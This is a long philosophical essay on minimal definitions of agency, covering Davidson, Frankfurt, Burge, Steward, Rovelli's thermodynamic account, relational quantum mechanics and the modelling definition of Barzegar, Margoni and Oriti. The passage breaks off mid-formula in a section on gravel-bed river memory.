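# Minimal definitions of agency: can building a model of the environment be enough?

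## The standard account of agency and the case for a weaker one

An agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that capacity. Both words have a wide and a narrow use. In the wide use, anything that brings about a change is an agent, such as a solvent or a river that wears down rocks. The earliest recorded English example of "agent", in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, means a force that can act on matter, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*. Philosophers usually have the narrow use in mind, in which someone who throws a stone is an agent but the stone is not. They usually define an agent in this sense as something that can do things intentionally.

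Many things fall somewhere between a thrown stone and the person who throws it. A spider crosses a floor, a bacterium swims toward sugar, a thermostat keeps a room near 20 degrees, and it is hard to say which of them acts. Some physicists, philosophers and theorists of artificial life (who study lifelike behaviour in artificial systems) have looked for a definition that requires more than causal contact but not intentions. In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, for instance, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) count any system as an agent if it processes information, models its environment and uses the model in later interactions.

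A weak definition of this sort can fail in two ways. It may be so broad that every physical interaction counts as agency, as it did for the alchemists. Or its key words, such as "model" or "goal", may presuppose beliefs and purposes, in which case it only renames the mental states it was meant to avoid.

### The standard account

The modern account of agency goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* distinguishes a standard conception of action, which both philosophers share, from a standard theory, which builds on Davidson alone.

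On the standard conception, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. Suppose you come home at night and turn on the light, and this alerts a burglar. Turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same event, which is intentional under the first description but not the second, because you didn't know anyone was there. Alerting the burglar is still something you did, because the event is intentional under the first description. A stumble on the stairs isn't intentional under any description, so it merely happened to you.

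Davidson's theory adds an account of what makes an event intentional. The lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* reduce it to two claims. The first is that a reason for acting consists of a pro-attitude (roughly, a desire) towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The second is that the reason causes the action. For example, your desire to have the room lit and your belief that flipping the switch will light it together cause you to flip the switch.

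Davidson saw that an action takes more than a suitable mental state causing the matching movement. Suppose a climber holding another man on a rope intends to be rid of the weight, and the intention so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His intention caused the movement, but the rope slipped, so letting go was not something he did. The theory must therefore require that mental states cause the movement in the right way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cases like the climber's as the theory's most serious and persistent problem. Many later philosophers, including Michael Bratman, have also stopped treating an intention as just a belief paired with a desire. They give it a separate role in planning and guiding action.

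On the standard account, a being is an agent only if it has states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, organised so that they would cause the right movements in the right way. Davidson thought that only creatures with language meet this standard. Steward (2022), in *Animal Agency*, explains why the doubt about animals should be taken seriously. A dog may not distinguish cats from squirrels, or trees from bushes, so it is unclear whether it can believe that the cat is up the tree. A bird in its first breeding season picks out moss and grass with care and weaves them well, but it may have no notion of what a nest is for, so it is unclear whether it can intend to build one. Yet animals plainly do things, so if a theory of action implies that they never act, perhaps the theory is wrong.

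### Intention, aboutness, perception and consciousness

Arguments for a weaker account differ in which parts of the standard account they drop, and the similar terms make these differences easy to miss. An intention is a mental state of commitment to doing something. "Intentionality", in the philosophers' technical sense, is the property of being about something, which both beliefs and maps have. An intentional state is any mental state that is about something, whether or not it is an intention.

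*Intention* (Thompson, 1998) gives a version of Anscombe's shopper example in which a man goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what is in his basket. The two lists may match word for word, and both are about the contents of the basket. But if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs work like the detective's list and intentions like the shopper's. Every intention has aboutness, but many things with aboutness are not intentions. A definition of agency that drops intentions but still requires a representation of the environment therefore keeps aboutness.

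Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) insists on distinguishing perception from mere sensing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge holds that a perceptual state singles out a particular thing and groups it with others, and can get either wrong. It needs no concepts and no sentences in the head. Sensing requires less. An alga turns when light strikes its membrane, and a chain of chemical reactions can explain the turn without anything in the alga that represents the light, correctly or incorrectly.

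Consciousness, the having of some subjective point of view, comes apart from intention as well. Steward mentions people who absent-mindedly scratch an itch or fiddle with their jewellery: they are conscious, and they are doing something, but they neither intend nor even want to do it. (Some theorists make a minimal grade of consciousness a condition of agency in its own right.)

### Frankfurt's spider: agency without intentions

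In 1978 Harry Frankfurt compared a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs move in exactly the same way because a child has tied strings to them and is working it like a puppet. In the one case the spider moves its legs. In the other the child does. The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* lay out what is meant to follow:

1. In the lives of spiders there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
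2. The contrast in human lives is the same one.
3. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate.
4. So, from 1 and 3, intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So, from 2 and 4, intention cannot explain it in humans either.

If the argument works, intention is the wrong criterion for action in all agents, not just spiders. Frankfurt proposes guidance instead. On his account, a movement is an action when the agent guides its course, which requires a mechanism that would correct the movement if it strayed.

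Real spiders challenge step 3. *Portia* is a genus of jumping spider that hunts other spiders, and the slides *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?* present an experiment on it. Each spider began on top of a central pole, from which it could see a lure placed at random on one of two ramps. It had to climb down to the floor, where it could no longer see the lure, and then find the one pole that led up to it. Sometimes this meant walking past the wrong pole or heading directly away from the lure. The spiders had never used or seen these routes, yet they chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one.

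That looks like carrying out a plan. (Another of *Portia*'s habits is weaker evidence. It circles round behind a spitting spider, but takes the short way head-on if the prey is carrying eggs in its mouth and so is reluctant to spit. A fixed response to each sort of prey would produce the same behaviour.)

Frankfurt's defenders can pick a simpler animal, but that makes step 1 less obvious even as it makes step 3 safer. They can also define intention more exactly. If an intention is an element in a plan, *Portia* may be unusual among spiders in having intentions. If it is any representation that guides movement, ordinary spiders may well have intentions too, and the argument loses its example. The lecture notes *questions about intentional action* (2009) similarly conclude that a spider acts intentionally if that means guiding its own behaviour, but not if it means acting self-consciously and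 deliberately.

A follower of Davidson can better reply by rejecting step 2. The spider acts, but in a simpler sense, and the standard theory describes intentional agency as one important kind among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the less demanding way to read the theory. This reading allows that the spider is an agent and still blocks step 5. Frankfurt's argument then supports only the more modest claim that some agency doesn't require intentions. That claim leaves open whether such agency involves aboutness, since a spider may guide its legs using states that represent the ground in front of it.

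### Burge's single cells: agency without perception

Burge goes further and thinks that agency probably extends to paramecia, single-celled organisms that swim using hairlike cilia. He reasons that swimming and eating are active behaviours in any organism, so paramecia act when they swim or eat. On his view, they sense their surroundings without perceiving or otherwise representing them, so some agents represent nothing, and a theory that requires agents to have beliefs or intentions over-intellectualises agency.

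The argument depends almost entirely on its opening premise, which needs a principle behind it because Burge does not want all behaviour to count as action. He classes shivering, coughing, sneezing and a deer's freezing in the headlights as passive, even though whole animals do these things. He proposes that an action is coordinated behaviour by the whole organism that issues from its "central behavioral capacities". In larger animals this means, roughly, that the central nervous system controls the behaviour. In a paramecium it means something analogous.

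Pollon's *Agency in the Natural World* (2019) looks for an analogue of central control in single-celled organisms. The nucleus is the obvious candidate, but through gene expression it regulates virtually everything the cell does, including digestion. The cell membrane is a more plausible controller of swimming. However, it does not directly control cell division, which should count as action because it is the single-celled version of mating, and it does control the movement of materials in and out of the cell, which should not count. The criterion also fails for animals with brains, since the hypothalamus starts shivering and the brain stem controls coughing, and neither is an action. Read this way, central control turns all behaviour into action. The criterion could be narrowed to fit Burge's examples, but Pollon argues that it would then become an account in terms of representation, which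 Burge wanted to avoid.

Burge acknowledges that he bases his notion on examples and that his principle is not a definition. Pollon replies that if an account keeps its examples whatever biologists find, no finding could refute it. This is a little harsh, because Burge never says that a single organ must do the controlling, as Pollon concedes in a footnote, and "central" might mean that many parts work together. But parts also work together in digestion and in a cell's daily rhythm. The objection seems to me to show that a criterion is missing, though not that none could exist.

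Fulda thinks there is a middle ground between mere mechanism and full cognition. On this view, bacteria adapt too well to be automata, but they lack the open-ended responsiveness to rational norms that thinkers have. Fulda defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, meaning the opportunities for action that surroundings offer, and holds that it does not presuppose cognition. But sugar is an opportunity only for something that stands to gain by feeding, so a definition of this kind still needs an account of gain that does not bring in wanting.

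### Steward's higher floor

Helen Steward agrees with Frankfurt that animals can act without beliefs or intentions, but she stops well short of Burge, who extends agency even to the paramecium.

Her case against requiring beliefs draws partly on developmental psychology. *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2009), an earlier paper with the same title, describes experiments in which twelve-month-old infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over an obstacle to reach a large one. Once the obstacle was gone, the infants looked longer at the old jump than at a new straight approach, as if the needless jump surprised them. Infants seem to expect a goal and an efficient route to it well before they can attribute beliefs to anyone. So understanding what an agent is does not depend on understanding what a belief is, and a creature could be an agent without having beliefs.

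The evidence from infants is more about the concept of agency than about which things are agents, since the infants treated circles on a screen as agents even though they were not. Steward argues separately that the adult concept also makes sense without reference to belief.

That adult concept is richer than the infants'. *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020), a blog digest of Steward's 2012 book, quotes its four features. An agent can move at least some parts of something we think of as its body. It is a centre of some form of subjectivity. At least some rudimentary intentional states, such as trying, wanting or perceiving, properly belong to it. And it settles certain matters about its own movements, so that they are not just the inevitable result of what went before. The list no longer includes belief and intention, but it still requires a point of view and states that are about something.

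One argument for keeping those two is that an agent has a body, whereas a stone simply is one, and Steward thinks it likely that nothing can have a body in this sense without some mental capacities. This doesn't mean that a mental state causes everything the agent does, as the absent-minded scratcher shows. Another argument concerns settling. If water temperature and acidity fix every movement of a paramecium, the paramecium has nothing left to settle, and the movements belong to its mechanism. Steward compares the paramecium to a self-driving car. A cow wandering across a field looks different, because it seems that the cow might have gone another way at another moment, even with everything beforehand the same.

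A serious drawback of this account is that it makes agency itself incompatible with determinism, a position that the review *AJP Book Note* calls agency incompatibilism. Few people who want a modest definition will want one that depends on how that dispute is resolved. Steward grants that much remains to be said about how a result can be neither determined nor a matter of chance. A critic can add that the cow may differ from the paramecium only in having more complicated machinery, in which case we are attributing settling to whatever we cannot predict.

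Few now hold that agency requires intention. Pacherie (2026) begins *Agency*, a short book in Cambridge University Press's Elements series, by objecting that taking human intentional action as the model makes it hard to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. Pacherie then asks what minimal conditions simple behaviour must meet to be genuine agency, before turning to conscious and joint agency. The current dispute is over those minimal conditions. If there are several kinds of agency, defenders of a weak definition must also explain why the simplest kind counts as agency at all.

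### Mutual information and machines

Weak definitions come mostly from people who like to state things exactly, and two pieces of mathematics turn up again and again. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one system reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty has its own measure, entropy, written H. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and two independent fair coins have 2 bits between them. For systems X and Y,

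I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y),

where H(X,Y) is the entropy of the pair taken together. Take two fair bits that always agree. Each has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does the pair, because it can only be 00 or 11. The mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the bits are independent, the pair has 2 bits of entropy and the answer is 0. If the second bit copies the first correctly nine times in ten, they share about 0.53 bits.

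The formula is symmetric in X and Y. It does not show which one affects the other, whether a third thing affects both, or whether either is about the other. For example, a river bed shares exactly as much information with past floods as they share with it.

A machine here has a set of internal states, an update rule f and an output rule g. In state s, it outputs g(s), and input i moves it to state f(s, i). A thermostat, for example, can have two states, On and Off. Its update rule sends it to On below 19 degrees and to Off above 21, and leaves the state unchanged in between. Its output rule runs the heater only in On. At 20 degrees, the heater may be running or not, depending on whether the room was last below 19 or above 21. If those two histories are equally likely, the state carries 1 bit of information about the past.

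If position is all that matters, a doorstop is a machine with a single state, "in place". A system with one state has no entropy, so it shares 0 bits of information with anything else. If the doorstop's state also includes its temperature, it shares information with the weather.

### Four tests for a definition

The doorstop example and the problems with Frankfurt's, Burge's and Steward's accounts show why a definition of agency needs constraints. Four tests cover most of these problems.

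The simplest test is the exclusion test, which requires a definition of agency to rule out some systems that interact with their surroundings. Pollon uses a biological version, which requires action to be a distinct part of behaviour, and criticises Burge's principle for failing it.

A definition of agency passes the redescription test if a system's status as an agent does not change when only its description does. The standard conception does well on this test because one suitable description is enough to make the event an action, even if it can also be described as "alerting the burglar". Steward retells an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett that shows the danger of failing the test most clearly. If we attribute to a lectern the belief that it is at the centre of the civilised world and the desire to stay there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. If such a description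 were enough for agency, everything would be an agent. A definition may still specify which description to use, provided it gives a reason.

Dennett's own answer to the lectern example leads to the explanation test, which requires that calling a system an agent explain something that saying "it interacts" does not. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. With a chess computer, reasoning about its information and goals spares us an astronomically long physical calculation. That is a real gain, but only for predictors who, like us, can't do the calculation, and a definition that passes the explanation test in this way may have trouble with redescription.

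The last test is independence, which requires that the terms of the definition not presuppose intentional states. Pollon's requirement of representation-neutrality is similar. Agents may still have beliefs or perceptions, but one should be able to apply the definition without first finding out whether they do. The standard account fails this test, though that is not a defect in a theory of human action. Steward's account also fails, since her list includes wanting and perceiving. Some philosophers would expect every candidate to fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several who argue that nobody can build an account of action out of simpler components.

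Six systems are useful test cases for any definition of agency: a river bed, a hot body cooling in air, an electron, a doorstop, a thermostat and a bacterium.

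## Agency as physical interaction: Rovelli's account

The hot body example comes from the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who uses it to show how little a system needs in order to make a choice. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) asks how we can think of agents as free to do one thing or another when every real agent is a physical system that obeys the laws of nature. He argues that agency depends partly on how we describe events, because when we call something an agent, we ignore some of the physical links that determine what it does.

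A gas warms up when something compresses it, such as a person pushing a piston or wind driving a mass of air down a mountainside. Someone who studies only the gas doesn't ask why the person pushed or why the wind blew, so their account starts with the person or the wind and treats either one as an agent. A meteorologist who explains the wind by differences in pressure adds the earlier causes, and in that account the wind is no longer an agent.

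We can therefore do physics without referring to agents. "If an agent compresses the gas, it warms up" means no more than "whenever something compresses the gas, it warms up". Rovelli adds that, conversely, we can restate any law of the form "whenever this, then that" as a law about what happens when a free agent does this.

### Five kinds of agent

Rovelli distinguishes five kinds of agent, which overlap, by what we assume about the reasons for their behaviour:

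- An external agent is any system whose reasons for behaving as it does we simply disregard. To someone studying the Moon's surface, a meteorite that hits it is an external agent.
- An internal agent has complex internal dynamics that we could reconstruct, like a computer that controls a door.
- A random agent has genuinely probabilistic dynamics, which quantum theory can supply.
- An independent agent has internal dynamics too complex for us to reconstruct, like a man deciding whether to open the door.
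- A supernatural agent obeys neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws. Rovelli sets this kind aside because it would contradict what we know of physics.

The most important distinction in Rovelli's account is between internal and independent agents. A chess computer is an internal agent because it picks its moves by rules. Anyone who knows the program and the position can work out the move, so its choice produces no new information. Rovelli treats people the same way. If someone's values, memories and plans are enough to account for what they do, they are also an internal agent. If not, microscopic details must determine what they do, and they are an independent agent.

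### Why agents affect only the future

An agent can change the future but not the past, although the elementary laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. When one billiard ball hits another, we say that the collision changed the second ball's later motion, because we hold its earlier motion fixed. If we held its later motion fixed instead, we would say that the collision changed its earlier motion, and that description would fit the collision just as well.

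Rovelli thinks this is incomplete, because our choices really are asymmetric in time. Given the same macroscopic past, a person can bring about different macroscopic futures. The only basic law that distinguishes past from future is the second law of thermodynamics, under which total entropy tends to rise. (Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can observe on the large scale.) Rovelli therefore concludes that the direction of agency must come from rising entropy. He later extended the argument to causation in general in *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (2022).

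On this account, a choice is a fork in the world's macroscopic history, where N possible histories coincide until the agent acts and differ afterwards. This is compatible with determinism, because many microscopic states fit the same macroscopic past, and small differences between them can grow into large ones. The fork appears only in a description that leaves out the microscopic differences.

### A hot body that chooses

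Rovelli adapts a model from *Memory and entropy* (2020) to show that rising entropy can produce such a fork. In that model, fast balls bounce around a room and occasionally strike one of several pendulums that hang almost at rest. A widely swinging pendulum is a trace of a past collision. Agency reverses the roles in memory, so an action is a trace that a system leaves on the world rather than one that the world leaves on a system.

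The agent in the new model is a hot body at temperature T. Its world consists of N subsystems at a lower temperature T₀. Every t seconds, on average, the body touches one subsystem at random and passes it some heat. The body cools slowly, with a thermalisation time τ much longer than t, so the temperature difference lasts. The subsystems share out their heat in much less than t, so they return to a common temperature before the next contact.

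After each contact, one subsystem is briefly hotter than the others, and nobody could have predicted which one from the earlier macroscopic state. In Rovelli's sense, the body has chosen among N alternatives, which produces log₂ N bits of information.

The entropy increase follows in two steps. During one interval the body's temperature falls by a fraction t/τ. If its heat capacity (the heat it loses per degree of cooling) is C, it gives up heat

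Q = C T (t/τ).

The body's entropy falls by Q/T and the world's rises by Q/T₀, which is larger because T₀ is lower. The total increase is

ΔS = Q/T₀ − Q/T = C (t/τ) (T − T₀)/T₀.

Rovelli then argues that the information must come from somewhere, and that the rise in entropy is the only possible source. With k for Boltzmann's constant, which converts between the units of information and those of thermodynamic entropy, this gives

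ln N ≤ ΔS/k.

Suppose that C is 1000k, t/τ is 0.01, the world is at 300 kelvin and the body is at 450, so the temperature difference is half the world's temperature. At each contact the body's entropy falls by 10k and the world's rises by 15k. The total entropy increase, ΔS, is 5k, so N is at most e⁵, or about 148 alternatives, which is a little over 7 bits. If the body were also at 300 kelvin, ΔS would be zero and N could only be 1, so there would be no choice.

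Rovelli's own formula has 2 where this one has e, and would give 32, because he treats one bit as an entropy of k rather than k ln 2. A less obvious problem is that he makes the heat loss proportional to T, as if the body were cooling towards absolute zero. In *Memory and entropy*, the temperatures of the two systems converge, which is more realistic. If the heat loss is instead proportional to T − T₀, the entropy increase in the example is only about 1.7k, and N is at most 5. The exact limit therefore depends heavily on the details, but under either cooling law, choice requires a temperature difference.

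The limit also depends on the premise about where information comes from, not on how heat flows in the model. N is just the number of subsystems, and the equations for Q and ΔS would allow the same body to heat one subsystem out of a thousand.

### Which systems qualify

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti call Rovelli's account "weak" and object that it makes every interacting system an agent. They are right about external agents, and Rovelli more or less says so when he allows that, in a wide sense, any system that affects another is an agent. A river bed that steers water, an electron that repels other electrons and a doorstop that holds a door are all external agents if we don't ask why they have these effects. This is again the alchemists' sense of the word, which fails the exclusion test.

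Rovelli sets stricter requirements for independent agency. The interaction must be unpredictable and irreversible, have a detectable macroscopic effect in the future, and produce information. A doorstop at room temperature has no temperature difference to make a choice possible. A thermostat follows a known rule, so it is an internal agent. A river bed carved by floods is closer to a memory than to an agent, because the world left the trace on it. A lone electron has no macroscopic description of its own, and Rovelli holds that agency makes no sense at the microscopic level except as a metaphor. So Barzegar and colleagues' objection doesn't hold against this part of the account.

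But some very simple things still count as agents under Rovelli's definition. One is a log fire that occasionally spits a spark onto one patch of a rug. The fire is hotter than the rug, it loses little of its heat with each spark, and we can't predict where the next one will land. A mug of tea that cools smoothly doesn't count, because its effect on the room is predictable. The chess computer, which responds to every move its opponent makes, is not an independent agent either.

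This is the reverse of what anyone who thinks that agents respond to their surroundings would expect. Where the spark lands doesn't depend on any information in the fire about the rug. Similarly, the hot body in Rovelli's model needs no record of its subsystems, let alone a model of them. It would heat one at random whatever had happened before. The account explains why choices affect only the future and why making them increases entropy, but the explanation applies equally to sparks.

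Another problem is that the definition attributes no beliefs to the agent but still depends on what observers can know. An independent agent is one whose dynamics are too complex "for us" to reconstruct. A bacterium presumably qualifies today, but if biologists learned to predict its every turn, it would become an internal agent without changing in any way. Rovelli can reply that the macroscopic variables are not arbitrary, because their future values must be nearly predictable from their present values alone. Once we have chosen the variables, where those predictions fail is a fact about the world. But Rovelli also defines them as variables we have access to, and a being with other senses or instruments would have access to different ones.

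### Observers in relational quantum mechanics

Barzegar and colleagues connect Rovelli's view of agency with his interpretation of quantum mechanics, which also gives a role to every physical system. In textbook quantum theory, an undisturbed system evolves smoothly, often into a combination of several possible states, but measuring it gives one definite result. The theory doesn't specify which interactions count as measurements or what can carry one out.

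Relational quantum mechanics, which Rovelli proposed in the 1990s, needs no special class of observers. When any two systems interact, a variable of one takes a definite value relative to the other. Suppose a physicist in a sealed laboratory measures the spin of a particle and finds it up. The spin is then up relative to the physicist, but it has no definite value relative to a colleague outside who has not yet interacted with the laboratory. Neither description is more correct. *Why does the wavefunction 'collapse' in relational approaches to quantum mechanics?* (2026) lists "No Anthropocentricism" among the interpretation's postulates, meaning that all physical systems can play the role of observers.

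If being an observer in this sense is enough to be an agent, everything is an agent. Barzegar and colleagues object that the word "agent" then adds nothing to "interacting system". They also argue that such a thin notion of agency doesn't help with quantum mechanics, because it clarifies nothing beyond what the relational interpretation already clarifies without it.

In *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?*, Evans describes a related objection about knowledge from the physicist Časlav Brukner. Suppose two qubits (quantum systems with two distinguishable states, such as the spins of two electrons) interact and become correlated. We can describe their joint state as a correlation between up and down, but also as one between left and right. If a correlation were knowledge, the first qubit would know both whether the second is up or down and whether it is left or right, but quantum theory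 doesn't allow both to be definite at once. Brukner also assumes that different states of knowledge must be perfectly distinguishable, and a qubit doesn't have enough distinguishable states for all four answers. Correlation alone is therefore not knowledge in the ordinary sense.

In *Relational Quantum Mechanics is about Facts, not States*, Di Biagio and Rovelli (2021) agree that qubits are not observers, because qubits are not decision-making agents that can process information. They add that the contrary view was never part of relational quantum mechanics, though they admit that its literature has used the word "observer" loosely. They claim that facts can occur relative to any physical system. They would reserve "observer" for cases such as a scientist or a large system that stores memories, where contact with the environment makes the facts stable.

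In *Relative Information, Relative Facts* (2025), Di Biagio and Rovelli separate the notions further. They define relative facts using mutual information. The value of A is a fact relative to B if knowing B would remove all uncertainty about A, and the set of facts relative to B is B's perspective. Perspectives now belong only to variables that can have definite values together, rather than to whole quantum systems. This deals with Brukner's two descriptions, because up-or-down and left-or-right now belong to different perspectives. An electron's spin along one axis can have a perspective, but it is "clearly not an observer". Depending on the account, observers must also store a lot of information, keep stable records or communicate them. Some interpretations also require them to be agents.

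The relational interpretation therefore doesn't imply that everything is an agent. Barzegar and colleagues partly allow for this, since they object to whatever agency the interpretation might need, and as currently formulated, it needs none. Their objection does count against anyone who calls every interacting system an agent, as Rovelli does when he uses the word in his "wide sense".

Terris (2026), in *The Informational Observer in Relational Quantum Mechanics*, argues that an observer needs more than interaction, because science depends on comparing results, which can't be done in a single momentary interaction. Terris requires an observer to record outcomes, retain the records, and relate them coherently over time. A lone qubit can interact, but it would need further parts to store the information to count as a full observer. Oddly, the same person may be an observer in one series of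 interactions and not in another, depending on whether the records fit together. These conditions exclude the hot body, whose subsystems lose the trace of each contact before the next. But they don't require an observer to use its records, so a system could meet them all without acting.

Evans reintroduces agency by tying observers to bodies. Quantum theory doesn't specify how to divide the world into a system, an apparatus and an environment, yet the division affects which variables have stable values. Evans proposes that our bodies, and the instruments we build to suit them, determine the division. On this view, people agree about measurement results because they have similar bodies and use similar tools. Evans presents this as a refinement or special case of the relational view, and concedes that it only rearranges the measurement problem, since we would still need to know which interactions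 involve an agent. The proposal can't answer that question because it uses embodied agents to explain measurement and takes for granted what makes something an agent.

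## Agency as modelling: the proposal of Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti

A log fire can count as an agent on Rovelli's account because he leaves out how a system uses the information it receives. Barzegar and colleagues base their definition on this use. They define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment in a way "geared towards successive interaction", meaning that the model affects what the system does next.

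The definition has three conditions. An agent acquires information from its environment, organises it into a model, and uses the model in later interactions. A very complex system that never interacts with its surroundings fails the first condition, and one that interacts but lacks a suitable internal structure fails the second. The definition doesn't specify what agents are made of, so finding out which systems satisfy it requires experiment and observation.

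The definition doesn't mention purposes either, though Barzegar and colleagues think the third clause gives it a minimal kind of normativity. Normativity usually means that things can go better or worse for the system itself. Here it means only that the model informs later interactions, which a model can do even if no outcome is better for the system than any other.

### Data models and levels of agency

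The second clause requires much less than a map or a simulation. The simplest kind of model is a data model, a set of categories with relations between them. For example, temperature readings might fall into the categories "below 19 degrees", "19 to 21" and "above 21", related by "colder than". Barzegar and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of a data model by counting its categories, then the relations between pairs of categories, then the relations among three, and so on.

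The same data can support many data models, so something must determine which patterns to keep and which readings to ignore as useless or unreliable. In more complex agents, goals can do this. An agent's other models also influence which data models it can build, an idea that Barzegar and colleagues take from the philosopher Sabina Leonelli. They infer that a more developed agent will build a more complex data model from the same data, so that we could compare agents by their data models. But a more developed agent may sometimes build a simpler one. For example, a doctor who understands a disease may sort patients by one test result, while a novice writes down twenty symptoms.

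Above the simplest data models, the proposal has a rough scale, adapted from the physicist Hans Briegel:

1. At the lowest level, the system only sorts its inputs into categories.
2. At the next level, there are feedback loops inside the system, so its data models affect one another.
3. At the third level, the system also stores patterns from its own history and gives them weights. Its response to a new input depends on these patterns as well as on the input.
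4. In an extension of the third level, the system combines stored patterns into situations it has never met, and uses them to predict what would happen.

Simple reflexes are at the bottom of this scale, and a person who imagines being caught in the rain and takes an umbrella is at the top.

### Can one electron be an agent?

Barzegar and colleagues state that a system can have high mutual information with its environment, meaning that the two share a lot of information, without modelling that environment. They add two physical requirements. The system must have more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which its state can vary), and its degrees of freedom must interact in some specific way. Higher-level agents also need something like a central processor.

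Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti conclude that an elementary particle can't be an agent, because it has no parts. Four electrons together might have enough structure. Yet they also accept that a single electron could qualify if it categorised its interactions by its position and spin. They admit that this is counterintuitive.

The two claims conflict because parts are not the same as degrees of freedom. An electron has no known parts, but it has several degrees of freedom. Even a featureless particle has three, one for each direction in which it can move. Judging simplicity by degrees of freedom would therefore exclude almost nothing in physics from being an agent, while judging it by parts would exclude the electron, however its spin behaves.

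The requirement that the degrees of freedom interact is more useful, and an electron on its own doesn't clearly meet it. Far from any field, its spin and motion evolve independently to a very good approximation. A non-uniform magnetic field links them by pushing the electron in opposite directions depending on whether its spin is up or down. If an earlier magnetic pulse flipped the spin, the electron carries a record of the pulse that affects where it goes next. The electron then seems to satisfy all three clauses, but only because the outside field makes its motion depend on the record.

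Physicists have built a working example that is about as small. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) required the observer in a quantum experiment to acquire information about another system and use it to determine its later actions, rather than only become correlated with what it measures. Their simplest version, the reflex agent, has a single qubit as its memory. One gate copies the value of the measured qubit, 0 or 1, into the memory. The next gate switches a third qubit on if the value is 1 and leaves it off if the value is 0. On an IBM quantum computer, the memory and the third qubit agreed in 95.8% of the runs that tested this.

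Whether this counts as an agent under Barzegar and colleagues' proposal depends on where we draw its boundary. Laux and Cavalcanti count the third qubit as part of the environment, which leaves an agent with one two-valued degree of freedom and, as they say, no internal model. If we keep the same circuit but draw the boundary around the memory and the third qubit together, the agent has two interacting degrees of freedom.

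### Agency that depends on a perspective

Barzegar and colleagues accept that agency depends on how we describe a system. They call their account perspectival, meaning that a theory or model determines which systems count as simple and which as complex. An atom can be an agent if we regard it as a collection of particles, but not if we regard it as a single thing. An ant can be an agent, and an anthill can be one too in the right context.

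The ant case differs from the atom case because an ant and an anthill are different systems, so we can give a different answer for each without contradiction. The atom is one system, and whether it is an agent changes with the description. This fails the redescription test unless there is a reason to prefer one description.

It is hard to say which description of the atom should determine whether it is an agent. If one suitable description is enough, as on the standard conception of action, the atom always has the complexity that agency requires, because a physicist can always describe its parts. If the right description is the one that suits our purposes, a chemist and a nuclear physicist could disagree about whether the same atom is an agent and both be right.

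Some researchers think that every definition of agency has this feature. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that we can attribute agency only relative to a frame, which is a set of choices about what to count as the system's boundary, its actions, its goals and its adaptation to the environment. When someone holds a stick, for example, we can draw the boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Goals are even easier to assign, since we could say that a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. *Agents and Devices* (2018) takes a similar position, arguing that we can describe every physical system either as an agent that pursues goals or as a device that responds mechanically. It proposes calculating how probable each description is, given the system's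 behaviour and the observer's background knowledge.

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of the perspective and not of the system. But a property can be relative and still objective. A train's velocity depends on the reference frame, and physicists have an exact rule for converting it between frames. There is no comparable rule for agency yet. Abel and colleagues say that they have no rigorous definition of a frame and no settled way to choose one, though they suggest that we might prefer the frame that predicts or explains the most. Without a conversion rule or a way to choose a frame, it is hard to see what two people who disagree about the atom could learn from each other.

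### Two ways out

Barzegar and colleagues consider two responses to the case of the electron. The first keeps the definition and grades agents by level, which makes the electron a very low-grade agent. A scale of modelling complexity could be useful, but it would be just as useful if we didn't call the systems at the bottom agents. Their own objection to Rovelli's wide sense of agency also applies to this response, because it is not obvious what calling an electron a low-grade agent adds to saying that its past affects its spin and its spin affects its motion.

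As a second response, they suggest raising the threshold with a condition borrowed from Barandiaran and colleagues, who define agency partly by self-maintenance. All physical systems would then fall into three tiers: systems in general, autonomous systems (whose parts form an irreducible network), and agents. Only an autonomous system could be an agent, so the electron would not qualify.

This would solve the problem, but it would make their agents a subclass of Barandiaran's, even though they present their own definition as the less demanding one. It also fits badly with their perspectivalism, because an autonomous system has to establish its own boundary, whereas they hold that the boundary between an agent and its environment can vary with context. They don't choose between the two responses.

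### The river-bed test

Barzegar and colleagues mention rivers only as an example of agency in the loosest sense, in which a river acts on the rocks along its banks. The following test applies their definition to a river bed, which they don't do themselves. It is a hard test for the definition because a river bed is a large system with many interacting parts, but few people would call it an agent.

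Gravel starts to move when the force of the water exceeds a threshold. Masteller, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling memory in gravel-bed rivers*, studied how this threshold changes in the Erlenbach, a steep stream in Switzerland. Gentle flows shift the grains into a tighter arrangement, which raises the threshold. Large floods break this arrangement and lower the threshold again. In dimensionless units, the threshold ranged from 0.03 to 0.26 over 23 years.

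The threshold then affects what the next flood does. A standard formula for the amount of gravel that moves is

q = 4(τ − τ_c)^1.5,

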